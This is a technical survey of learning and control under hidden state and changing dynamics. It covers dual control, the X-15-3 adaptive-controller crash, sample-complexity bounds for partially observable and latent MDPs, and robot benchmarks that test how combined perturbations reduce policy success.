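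Excitation can also destabilize the system if its frequency is too high. A command that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, where the omitted poles matter, made the system unstable, while a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second did not. Rohrs and colleagues therefore call for sufficient excitation at low frequencies, where the model is accurate.

In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström explained that under a constant command the controller can settle anywhere along a line of parameter values, and disturbances push it along that line. A sinusoidal command leaves only one point where it can settle. He suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding perturbations or switching off the adaptation, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

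### Dual control and a two-step problem

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term dual control in 1960 for problems in which an action both steers the system and provides information about it. The best action for steering may provide no information.

Suppose the boat starts one unit from its mark, and its thruster has strength 1 but an unknown sign θ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It has two steps:

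x₁ = 1 + θu₀ + w₀, x₂ = x₁ + θu₁ + w₁.

The pushes w are uniform between −1 and 1, the agent sees x₁ exactly before it chooses u₁, and the cost is x₁² + x₂². The expected cost of the first step is

1 + u₀² + 1/3,

because θ is as likely to help as to hurt. The cautious choice is therefore u₀ = 0. But then x₁ contains no information about θ, so the best second command is also zero, and the expected total cost is 3.

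Now suppose the agent sends a command u₀ between 0 and 1. If x₁ − 1 is above 1 − u₀, the sign must be positive, and if it is below −(1 − u₀), the sign must be negative. Otherwise, both signs remain equally likely. The chance of learning the sign turns out to be exactly u₀. If the agent learns it, it can cancel the whole displacement in the second step. The total expected cost is

1 + u₀² + 2/3 + (1 − u₀)·[1 + (1 − u₀)²/3].

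This is lowest at u₀ = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

| First command | Chance of learning the sign | Cost of step 1 | Cost of step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.34 | 1.48 | 2.82 |
| 0.59 | 59% | 1.68 | 0.77 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 |

Even the small probe of 0.1 lowers the total cost, because it adds 0.01 in the first step and removes 0.19 in the second. Probing would help even if the boat started exactly on its mark. The best first command would then be 0.27, which would reduce the total cost from 1 to 0.87.

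An agent that updates its joint belief correctly will still choose zero if it considers only the next step. To choose the probe, it has to account for what it will know later. This calculation becomes impractical with more than a few steps and unknowns, so methods used in practice approximate it.

### When probing does not pay

Probing may be too dangerous. Suppose there is an extra penalty P if the boat is more than two units from its mark after the first step. This can't happen if u₀ = 0, but a probe makes it happen with probability u₀/4. A very small probe saves about 2u₀ in the original problem and adds an expected penalty of Pu₀/4. If P is 8 or more, the best first command is zero again, and the agent doesn't learn the sign. If a probe makes a walking robot fall, the damage could outweigh everything the probe might reveal.

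The sensors may also fail to register the effect of a probe. If the boat's sensor is blank after the first step, a command of 0.59 incurs a penalty of 0.34 in that step and reveals nothing. Sometimes the sensors register the effect, but more than one cause could explain the readings. The vehicle with a half-strength motor and a speedometer that shows twice the true speed would give the same readings as a normal vehicle under any probe.

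Finally, θ may change before the agent can use what it has learned. If the thruster's sign flips between the two steps with probability 1/4, knowing the old sign is worth only a quarter as much in the second step, and if the probability is 1/2, it is worth nothing. Even when θ changes more slowly, the agent may need a strong probe to track it. In the example with an unknown thruster strength, an agent that needs a standard error of 0.1 within 100 steps must use a probe with variance 1, which roughly doubles the variance of the boat's position.

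### The X-15-3 accident

The 1967 crash of an X-15, a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, involved doubtful instruments, degraded control and an adaptive controller, but it only partly fits the mechanisms above. The aircraft, the X-15-3, was one of three X-15s and had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. In effect, it continually tested how high the gain could go before the loop became unstable.

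Engineers saw something close to bursting when they connected the MH-96 to a ground simulator. Very small movements had no effect because of play in the control linkage, so the gain could drift above the stability limit when the aircraft was steady. A larger movement then set off brief shaking. The engineers largely eliminated the problem by limiting actuator speed and making the gain fall faster.

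On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams launched on the 65th flight of the X-15-3. A minute later, an electrical disturbance began. The aircraft drifted off its heading, entered a spin at Mach 5 and came out of it in an inverted dive. Its adaptive flight control system, the MH-96, then began to oscillate, and the aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the electrical disturbance to arcing in the motor of an onboard experiment. Warning lights for the flight computer and the instruments came on, and the pilot had no backup source of reliable information at high altitude. They also conclude that he had no reliable control during the disturbance. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, however, the cockpit instruments were working accurately and the disturbance only slightly degraded control.

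The accident board blamed the heading error on distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. The main attitude instrument had two modes, and nothing showed which one was active, which NASA (2015) calls a primary contributing factor. Barshi and colleagues found that the pilot, Adams, responded as if the instrument were in the other mode. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experiments. Ground controllers could not see his heading and told him he was in "real good shape" about half a minute before he reported the spin.

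The MH-96 adaptive controller began to oscillate about seven seconds after the spin ended, and the aircraft broke up 17 seconds later. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so when controlling one used up the surfaces' available movement, the aircraft lost control of the other as well. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to structural loads from the oscillation, and think Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he switched to manual control.

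In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight with a reconstructed MH-96 controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces that controlled pitch and roll. The simulation reproduced the heading drift, the spin and the controller's oscillation, but not the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight.

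They conclude that with such a controller, every X-15 flight would have been safe. This goes beyond their evidence, because they assumed the size and form of the fault and replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller. Their simulation shows that a large actuator fault could have produced much of the sequence, but it can't show how much the misread display contributed. Their later paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), more cautiously examines how the aircraft and controller "might have led" to the crash.

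The accident is a good example of separate failures combining. Jeb Orr, an engineer who worked on NASA's later review, said that the controller's oscillation had seemed benign on its own but caused an accident in combination with other failures. The evidence that uninformative data caused the accident is weaker. The display is a simpler explanation for the pilot's heading error, and ground control had direct signs of trouble, including erratic telemetry and a report of warning lights. None of these accounts describes a slow parameter drift during quiet flight.

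The mechanism is closest to what happened on two earlier flights, when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. NASA found that large commands had saturated the electronics and hidden the oscillation that the MH-96 used to adjust its gain. Without that signal, the controller raised the gain further, although it was already too high.

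## How hidden state and changing dynamics raise the cost of learning

Even when an agent's actions produce informative data, the agent has to collect enough of it before the dynamics change again. Hidden state can increase the number of attempts this takes from a few dozen to about a million. A change in dynamics that would otherwise cause little trouble can then make learning practically impossible.

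### A combination lock

Suppose an agent must open a lock by pressing the correct one of four buttons at each of ten steps. One wrong press makes the attempt fail, and the agent earns a point only if the lock opens at the end. Each attempt is one episode.

If a light shows after every press whether the sequence is still correct, the agent can repeat the presses it knows and try a new button at the first unknown step. Each failure rules out one button at that step. There are three wrong buttons at each of the ten steps, so the agent fails at most 30 times before it knows the code, and 15 times on average. Without the light, the agent learns only whether the whole sequence was right, and on average it has to try about half of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences.

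Now let the code change every 1,000 episodes. With the light, the agent relearns each code at a cost of about 15 failures. Without it, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of finding a code before it expires. Over 100 million episodes, the average share of failed attempts is:

| Code | With the light | Without the light |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown but fixed | Almost 0% | 0.5% |
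| Unknown, new every 1,000 episodes | 1.5% | 99.95% |

If the baseline is an unknown, fixed code with a working light, adding the losses from each problem alone predicts a loss of about 2% when both are present. The actual loss is almost total. The first row shows that the missing light does no harm by itself, because an agent that knows the code can work out its progress from its own presses.

The size of the excess depends on how fast the code changes. If it changed at random in every episode, the agent would almost always fail even with the light, so removing the light could hardly raise its failure rate. If it changed every 10 million episodes, the agent without the light would fail about 5% of the time, so the excess would be less than 5 percentage points. The excess is very large only when the code lasts long enough for an agent with the light to learn it, but not for one without the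 light.

A little information also helps a great deal. If a single light shows after step 5 whether the first five presses were right, the agent can solve two problems one after the other, each with 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences. Its chance of opening the lock within 1,000 episodes then rises from 0.1% to 48%.

### How much the observations have to reveal

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, used a lock of this kind to prove a limit that applies to every learning algorithm. Each step has a good and a bad state that look identical. The final reward is a coin flip, which pays with probability 1/2 + ε after the right sequence and 1/2 after any other. Nothing before the final reward provides any information, so the problem is equivalent to finding the best of Kᴴ slot machines, where K is the number of actions and H the number of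 steps. Any algorithm needs on the order of

Kᴴ / ε²

episodes. For 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the constant in their proof implies that no algorithm can identify a randomly chosen code with a probability above 2/3 in fewer than about 1.46 million episodes. The moves themselves are deterministic, so the difficulty does not come from randomness in the dynamics.

Most real sensors reveal at least something about the state. In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) showed that this can be enough to avoid needing exponentially many samples. They take the matrix of the probability of each observation in each state, and call a POMDP α-weakly revealing if the matrix's smallest singular value is at least α at every step. Roughly, α measures how much the observation probabilities must change when the state probabilities change. For a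 light that is right with probability 1/2 + δ, α is 2δ, so it is 1 for a perfect light, 0.1 for a light that is right 55% of the time and 0 for one that flashes at random.

Their algorithm keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one. It then follows the optimal policy for the most favourable of these models. If that policy disappoints, the new data count against the model. The result is a bound on regret, the total reward that the agent gives up while learning, compared with the best policy. After k episodes, the regret is with high probability at most

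poly(S, A, O, H, 1/α) · √k,

where S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations, and "poly" stands for a polynomial. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√k, and the cost no longer grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

A polynomial number of episodes can still be too many if the dynamics change. With a light that is right 55% of the time, an agent needs about 540 tries to judge one button with 99% reliability. Testing as many as 30 buttons one at a time could take about 16,000 episodes. That is acceptable for a fixed code, but it is about 16 times as long as a code lasts if it changes every 1,000 episodes. Liu and colleagues also proved that some dependence on 1/α is unavoidable.

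If the agent needs m consecutive observations to distinguish the states, the amount of data needed can grow as Aᵐ⁻¹. The lock with a single light in the middle needs a similar amount, because the amount depends mostly on the longest stretch without information. These guarantees cover only the amount of data, and Liu and colleagues note that their algorithm is computationally inefficient.

### Visible states in an unknown environment

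Hidden dynamics can make learning just as hard when the state is visible. In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) studied agents that face one of M environments, drawn at random at the start of each episode. The agent always sees its state but not which environment it is in. A robot with accurate position readings would have this problem if one of its wheels were loose on some runs but not others. It would have to learn how it moves in each case without knowing on which runs the wheel was loose.

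They proved that some problems of this kind require on the order of

(SA/M)ᴹ / ε²

episodes to come within ε of the best return. In their hard example, one sequence of M actions earns a reward in one environment, and every wrong sequence earns nothing and reveals nothing. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) restates the result for n environments with n + 1 states, where the cost is on the order of Aⁿ⁻¹. With 4 actions and 11 environments, this is 4¹⁰ again.

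In the worst case, the data needed for learning grows exponentially with the number of environments, not with the length of the episode. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) presents the first sample-efficient algorithm for the general problem, designed to match the lower bound up to polynomial factors. Learning may therefore be manageable for a robot with two or three possible faults. Ten faults that can each be present or absent make 1,024 environments, although real faults usually have more in common than worst-case environments do.

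Learning no longer takes an exponential amount of experience if someone tells the agent after each episode which environment it was in. A mechanic could do this for the robot by inspecting its wheel after every run. Kwon and colleagues proved that regret then grows only with the square root of the number of actions taken and polynomially with the size of the problem. The same rate holds without this information if the environments differ enough in every state, the episodes are long enough and the agent starts with a reasonably good model.

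The experiments used random problems with 7 environments, 15 states, 3 actions and 30 steps per episode. The agent converged to the best policy when the environment was revealed afterwards. When it had to infer the environment and started from a poor model, it settled on a wrong model and a worse policy. Starting from a good model removed this difference.

### Whether the costs add or multiply

When the dynamics change over time, theorists often use dynamic regret, which compares the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also defines a variation budget, the total change in the transition probabilities and rewards over the whole run. For a type of scheduling problem with changing dynamics, *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025)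 derives a regret bound whose main part has the order

T^(2/3) · V^(1/3),

where T is the number of episodes and V measures the total variation. This agrees with established results for MDPs in which the state is visible. If V grows in proportion to T, so does the bound, and it no longer guarantees that the agent will catch up.

A rough calculation explains the exponents. Suppose the agent learns from its last n episodes. Its sampling error is about c/√n, and the data are out of date by about vn, where v = V/T is the drift per episode. The sum of the two errors is lowest at n = (c/2v)^(2/3), where it is about

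1.9 · c^(2/3) · v^(1/3).

Multiplying by T gives the bound, apart from constants. Poor sensors raise c because each episode provides less information. The two errors add for any given n, but their lowest possible sum is a product of powers of c and v. If worse sensors make c ten times as large, the loss rises by a factor of 4.6. If the drift becomes eight times as fast, the loss doubles. Both changes together raise the loss by a factor of 9.3, whereas adding the separate increases would give only 5.6. This is an illustration, not a theorem, and it must fail once the loss approaches the total reward the agent could earn.

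*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) analyses the same trade-off between more data and newer data. Its regret bound is the sum of a learning term and a drift term. In one simulation, a pendulum's maximum action gradually halved, starting at episode 10. An agent that assumed fixed dynamics then accumulated regret at a steady rate, while two versions designed for changing dynamics adapted.

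These results cannot be extended to hidden state just by changing a constant. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) points out that algorithms for MDPs with changing parameters do not apply when the state is unobserved. In *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information*, Musavi and Ornik (2026) studied an intermediate case, in which the agent sees the state only at certain times. Between observations, it keeps the same policy and acts as if the state had not changed.

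They divide the regret at each step without an observation into a sum of three parts: the errors from the last update, from outdated dynamics and from an outdated state. But the error from outdated dynamics itself depends on the product of the drift rate and the gap length, because a transition probability that can change by ε per step can change by gε over a gap of g steps. This product is much like the term cxy, which tests of single perturbations cannot measure.

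Musavi and Ornik's overall bound is too low in some cases because it does not fully include the error from an outdated state. In the two-state machine from the first section, neither the dynamics nor the rewards drift, and the best achievable return is the same from both states. If the agent plans without an exploration bonus, every term of the bound is zero, yet an agent that acts on an old reading loses a point whenever the machine's state differs from that reading.

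Ahmad, Vallés and Idaghdour, in *From Worst Case to Conditional Frontiers in Reinforcement Learning*, argue more generally that hidden state and changing dynamics multiply the number of samples an agent needs. They construct problems with K changes that take on the order of K·Φ samples, rather than K + Φ, where Φ is the number needed to learn one stretch of fixed dynamics with hidden state. The product follows from their assumption that data from one stretch give no information about any other, so K stretches take K times as many samples as one. This would also be true if the state were visible. In the lock, learning K new codes takes up to 30 × K failures with the light and about a million × K without it. If old codes returned, an agent that remembered them could do much better. The paper describes its results as a reinterpretation of existing lower bounds, not as new ones.

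Other theorems show a much milder combined effect. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, considers an agent that cannot see the full state and faces an opponent who adapts to its policy. If the observations are revealing enough and the opponent responds smoothly and has a limited memory, the regret grows as √T. The bound includes the factor √(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ measures the complexity of the world and d₂ that of the opponent's responses. With complexities of 9 and 16, this factor is 5, less than the 3 + 4 = 7 from adding the separate square roots. However, the opponent follows a fixed rule, so what the agent has to learn stays the same.

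Linear control with fixed but unknown dynamics is another relatively benign case. *Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026) cites results in which regret grows as about √T, whether the controller observes the state or only noisy outputs. Hiding the state does not change regret's growth rate in these results, though it may change the constant factor.

Changing dynamics can also make learning much harder without any hidden state. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) considers an opponent who can choose new transition probabilities in every episode. If the opponent can do this at every step, the regret must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. If the opponent can do it only at Λ fixed steps, such as those that pass through a vulnerable router in a network, the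 regret is exponential only in Λ.

### Learning bounds and losses at deployment

None of these bounds predicts how much return a trained walker will lose. They apply to learning over many episodes, whereas Banerjee and Goan's walker was no longer learning when they tested it. A lower bound also shows only that some problems in a class are hard. A walker with hidden joint angles may still receive its velocities and torso tilt, which makes it very different from a lock without a light.

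An upper bound only limits how large a loss can be, so subtracting upper bounds does not show how much the loss from two perturbations together exceeds the sum of their separate losses. If the bounds are 30% and 40% for the perturbations alone and 90% for both, subtracting gives an excess of 20 percentage points. But the actual losses could be 30%, 40% and 50%, in which case the two perturbations partly offset each other.

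Regret and excess loss also often use different benchmarks. Most theorems on hidden state measure regret against the best policy that uses only the available observations, whereas the benchmark for excess loss is performance under normal conditions. In the two-state machine with a three-step delay, the agent had an excess loss of 24%, but it followed the best fixed rule, so its regret against that rule was zero. An engineer who wants to know the loss at deployment has to measure or calculate it for the specific policy and system.

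### The epistemic POMDP

A trained policy can face a hidden-state problem even if it observes everything in its current environment. Ghosh (2021) explains why in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, drawing on a paper written with Rahme and others. Many possible environments agree with a limited set of training data but differ elsewhere. At deployment the agent is in one of them, and the training data don't determine which. This uncertainty turns an ordinary MDP into what they call an epistemic POMDP, in which the hidden variable is the environment.

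In one game, an agent sees an image and guesses its label until it is right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. Suppose it gives a new image a 60% chance of being a coat and a 40% chance of being a T-shirt, and may guess up to 20 times. In training, the best policy was to name the correct label every time, so the agent keeps guessing "coat". Its expected penalty is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Choosing randomly between the two labels each time would reduce the expected penalty to about 1, and switching to "T-shirt" after the first wrong guess would reduce it to 0.4. The image never changes, but a wrong guess provides information about the rule that assigns the labels.

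Ghosh and colleagues proved that the policies that generalize best, on average, across the environments that remain plausible are exactly those that maximize expected return in the epistemic POMDP. Such a policy may need to use memory, choose actions randomly or act to gather information. Computing one exactly is usually impractical, but their approximate method, LEEP, outperformed PPO on new levels in four video games from the Procgen benchmark.

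The walker had a similar problem. Its training under standard conditions provided no evidence about how it would move with a delayed actuator, so the changed dynamics were already a hidden variable before any sensor was masked. Masking sensors then made that variable harder to infer from the walker's movements.

### Imitating an expert that sees everything

Engineers can make learning with hidden state easier by revealing the state during training. In a simulator, they can first train an expert that sees the full state, then train a student to imitate it from camera images or other limited observations. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared this method, called privileged expert distillation, with reinforcement learning directly from the observations, and found that the better choice depends on how random the dynamics are.

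Suppose a camera identifies the state perfectly but goes blank in 10% of frames. If the dynamics are known and deterministic, one clear frame is enough, because the agent can calculate every later state from its actions. After three frames, the chance that it has not seen a clear one is 0.1%. If the dynamics are random, every blank frame leaves the agent unsure where its last action took it, even if every earlier frame was clear. Song and colleagues analysed a more general version of this model and showed that distillation is competitive under deterministic dynamics, but that random dynamics can cause an error that more training does not remove.

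The error arises because the expert never has to deal with uncertainty. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be on either side of an obstacle. Turning the right way earns 1 point, turning the wrong way earns 0, and stopping earns 0.8 on either side. The expert knows its position, so it always turns the right way and never stops. A student that can't see its position and reproduces the expert's mixture of turns earns 0.5 on average, while an agent that learns from its own rewards can discover that stopping earns 0.8. The expert also doesn't show the student how to look for a landmark, because it already knows where it is.

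Song and colleagues show that if the student can calculate its belief about the state exactly, the loss from imitation is at most twice the sum, over all steps, of the probability that its best guess of the state is wrong. With a 1% chance of error at each of ten steps, the loss is at most 20% of the maximum return. Over 1,000 steps with the same chance of error, the bound exceeds 100%, so it places no useful limit on the loss.

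They also ran experiments with a simulated walker, dog and humanoid, using policies that normally received the three most recent observations. Distillation became less competitive as they added more noise to the motors, which shows that the benefit of revealing the state during training can depend on the dynamics. The experiments do not measure the effect of an unknown θ, because the noise is randomness in the dynamics and not a fault that the agent has to identify.

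A student could perform better when it imitated an expert trained with extra motor noise instead of one trained for exactly the target environment. Training with the extra noise could also make the expert's actions easier to predict. Song and colleagues link this to smoothness, because a student that confuses two similar states makes a smaller mistake if the expert acts similarly in both.

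## What robot benchmarks found when perturbations were combined

Several robot benchmarks have combined perturbations on a larger scale than the walker experiment. Some combinations reduced performance more than the sum of their separate effects would predict, and others reduced it less. The largest performance drops may be partly due to how the tests were designed. Very few tests paired state uncertainty with dynamics uncertainty.

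### Many difficulties at once

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, turned most of the nine obstacles on their 2019 list into simulated tests called the Real-World RL Suite. One group of tests combined ten difficulties: late sensors, late actuators, late rewards, repeated actions, noisy readings, noisy commands, stuck sensors, missing sensors, extra state variables and changes in a physical parameter of the robot. They trained two learning algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, under these conditions for 30,000 episodes. D4PG earned these average returns:

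| Task | No difficulties | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Quadruped | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO lost more than D4PG on every task in the easy version, and its humanoid earned almost nothing.

For the easy version, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose settings at which each difficulty alone left the algorithms close to their best performance. The large combined losses could therefore be the sum of many small ones, without strong interactions. The easy version does not repeat any actions, so nine difficulties remain. If each reduced performance by 5% alone, the additive prediction would be a 45% loss, and D4PG lost 44% on the cart-pole and 48% on the walker. The humanoid's 89% loss is harder to explain this way, because each difficulty would have to cause a loss of about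 10%. The researchers did not test difficulties in pairs, so their results cannot show which ones interact, if any do.

In the easy version, the sensors and actuators were each three steps late, so part of the loss may come from the longer total delay of six steps. The algorithms also had to learn under the combined conditions, whereas Banerjee and Goan's walker learned under normal ones. Late rewards can make training much harder, though they cannot harm a policy that has finished training.

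Gu and colleagues suggest using Robust Gymnasium to combine noisy sensors with physical interference from people, but their published experiments do not test this combination. One experiment varies gravity and wind together, but both are changes in dynamics, and no runs vary only one of them for comparison.

### Pairs of perturbations

More recent tests of combined perturbations use vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. Most of these policies learn from recorded demonstrations instead of by trial and error, but the additive prediction also applies to them. Many of the tests build on LIBERO, a benchmark with 40 simulated tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate, where each run either succeeds or fails.

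Fei, Wang and colleagues (*LIBERO-Plus*, 2025) tested a policy called OpenVLA-OFT with six perturbations: changes to the object layout, background, lighting, camera position and robot's starting pose, and noise in the images. The policy succeeded in 97.1% of runs without perturbations and in 39% to 86% of runs with only one. They then tested all 15 pairs of perturbations, with 2,000 runs for each pair.

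To measure interaction, they used a covariance. Let s₀₀ be the success rate without perturbations, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one perturbation, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Dividing each rate by their sum S gives four shares, p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁, and the covariance is

Δ = p₁₁ − (p₁₀ + p₁₁)(p₀₁ + p₁₁).

Since the shares add up to 1, the first term can be multiplied by their sum without changing it. Most terms then cancel, which leaves

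Δ = p₀₀p₁₁ − p₁₀p₀₁ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁) / S².

The covariance is zero when s₁₁/s₀₀ = (s₁₀/s₀₀) × (s₀₁/s₀₀), which is the product prediction. If it is negative, the policy did worse than the product prediction, but not necessarily worse than the additive one.

All 15 pairs fell below the product prediction, but only seven fell below the additive prediction. These five pairs show the range:

| Perturbations | Additive prediction | Product prediction | Actual success |
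|---|---|---|---|
| Background and noise | 60.2% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| Background and camera | 46.0% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Layout and lighting | 56.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% |
| Layout and starting pose | 13.8% | 28.9% | 24.4% |
| Camera and starting pose | −0.7% | 23.1% | 19.1% |

Only the first two pairs had an excess loss above Banerjee and Goan's threshold of 5% of normal performance. Two out of 15 is 13%, the same share as for the walker, but with so few pairs the match could easily be a coincidence. The last pair shows the floor effect again, because the additive prediction is a success rate below zero.

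Fei and colleagues conclude that generalization is "intrinsically non-decomposable". Their significance test gives p-values below 0.05 for 12 of the 15 pairs. The test is conservative because it ignores that 2,000 runs can produce at most 2,000 successes. Accounting for this limit brings all 15 pairs below 0.05. The shortfall from the product prediction is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but for more than half of the pairs, adding the single losses overestimates the combined loss.

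### The same configuration under every condition

The dominance, product and additive predictions each assume a different overlap between the failures that two perturbations cause. Average success rates do not show which assumption is correct.

*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) introduced a benchmark called LIBERO-CTRL to measure the overlap directly. It has 400 configurations, ten for each LIBERO task. Each configuration fixes the initial positions and the settings of six perturbations, which alter the camera position, the lighting, the robot's starting pose, the image quality, the wording of the instruction and the actuators. The actuator perturbation can change the strength or direction of the robot's movements, delay them or add noise.

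The study tested six policies in a total of 50,400 perturbed runs. It ran each configuration seven times at each of three severity levels, once with each of the six perturbations alone and once with all six together. The combined run used the same settings as the single runs.

Three success rates summarize the results for a policy at one severity:

- S_indep is the product of the six single success rates.
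- S_conj is the share of configurations that succeed in all six single runs.
- S_sim is the share that succeed with all six perturbations at once.

Adding and subtracting S_conj splits the gap between the product and the combined result into two parts:

S_sim − S_indep = (S_conj − S_indep) + (S_sim − S_conj).

The first part, D, measures shared vulnerability and can be calculated from the single runs alone. If the same configurations tend to fail under several perturbations, more configurations survive all six than the product predicts, and D is positive. D was positive at every severity for five of the six policies. The sixth, PredVLA, failed almost every combined run, mainly because rewording the instruction was enough to make it fail. Shared vulnerability may also have reduced the shortfalls that Fei and colleagues found, since it raises combined success.

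The second part, I, measures the net change in outcomes when the perturbations act together. Sawada and Kasahara define an emergent failure as a configuration that succeeds in all six single runs but fails in the combined run. A compensated success is a configuration that fails in at least one single run but succeeds in the combined one. I is the rate of compensated successes minus the rate of emergent failures, so the two can cancel out and leave I close to zero even when many outcomes change.

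| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Total changed | I, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% | −4.0 |
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | 18.5% | −1.0 |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% | −11.0 |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.5% | −7.0 |

For UniVLA, 29.0% of outcomes changed, although the estimate of I was not clearly different from zero. The highest percentage of changed outcomes was 34.5%, for VLA-JEPA at medium severity. The 95% confidence interval for I excluded zero in 10 of the 18 combinations of policy and severity.

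### How much of this could be chance

At mild severity, VLA-JEPA failed 52 of the 400 combined runs. Of these failures, 39, or 75%, came from configurations that had succeeded in all six single runs. The reported rates imply the following counts:

| Single runs | Combined run succeeds | Combined run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six succeed | 313 | 39 | 352 |
| At least one fails | 35 | 13 | 48 |
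| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

Results from single-perturbation runs only weakly predicted the combined result. Of the configurations that had passed every single-perturbation test, 11% failed the combined run, compared with 27% of the others.

The 75% figure does not by itself show that the perturbations interact, because VLA-JEPA makes random choices and two runs of the same configuration can end differently. Suppose that each perturbation adds an independent 2.1% risk of failure, the same in every configuration, and that these risks accumulate without interacting. Then 88% of configurations would pass all six single tests, and 12% would fail the combined test. Passing the single tests would not change a configuration's chance of failing the combined test, so 88% of the combined failures would count as emergent, more than the 75% observed.

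Chance can also create compensated successes. If a policy fails 2% of runs regardless of the perturbation, about 11% of configurations will fail at least one of the six single tests. Nearly all of those configurations will then succeed in the combined test, even though no perturbation offset another.

Sawada and Kasahara repeated the whole evaluation for the three policies that make random choices, and the rates of emergent failures and compensated successes changed by less than three percentage points. The rates are therefore reliable, but in a sample of this size they would also be stable if the individual outcomes were due to chance. Running each configuration several times would be a stricter check, because it would show whether the same ones keep failing. Randomness in the policy is a less likely explanation for the results of OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, which are not among those three,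 though small differences between runs can still change the outcome when a policy barely succeeds or fails.

The clearest sign of an interaction is VLA-JEPA's result at medium severity. Its combined success rate was 11 points below S_conj, the share of configurations that survived every test of a single perturbation, and the repeat evaluation also supported a shortfall. For π0.5 at medium severity, the shortfall shrank from 7 to 3 points in the repeat and was no longer clearly different from zero. Neither result necessarily means that the combined loss exceeded the sum of the single losses, because a configuration that fails under three perturbations is subtracted once in S_conj but three times in the additive prediction.

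### Collapses that follow one perturbation

The largest apparent interactions come from *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark with 42 perturbations, of which 22 start with the run and 20 occur during it. The main tests apply them one at a time to 17 policies on eight tasks. Another experiment applies 20 combinations of two or three perturbations to five of the policies.

The paper summarizes each combination with the weakest-single gap, which is the success rate under the combination minus the lowest success rate under any one of its parts alone. This uses the dominance prediction as the baseline. If two perturbations each reduced success from 100% to 80% and their failures overlapped only by chance, the combined rate would be 64% and the gap −16 points, without any interaction. The paper states that a negative gap does not establish an interaction beyond independent failures adding up.

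Some of the gaps are far too large for independent failures to explain. One perturbation, labelled S09, changes the shape of an object or container and how the two fit together. Another, S13, changes the colour or texture of an object. The policies handled both well separately but almost always failed when they were combined:

| Policy | S09 alone | S13 alone | Additive prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
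| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 94.2% | 66.7% | 12.5% |
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 92.5% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 72.5% | 86.7% | 67.9% | 10.0% |
| FastWAM | 80.3% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 9.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5% | 99.2% | 89.2% | 12.9% |

The excess losses range from 54 to 76 percentage points. If they are genuine, they are larger than any in the walker experiment.

The change of colour may not have caused these failures. When S09 was combined instead with a timing fault between the arm and the gripper, success was 11.3% to 12.5%. With the timing fault and a new table texture, it was 10.0% to 12.9%. These changes have little in common, yet the result was almost the same each time and for all five policies. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so a success rate near 12.5% could mean that the policies succeeded on one task almost every time and failed on the other seven. This would happen if the combined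 tests used a harder version of S09, or one that made most of the tasks impossible.

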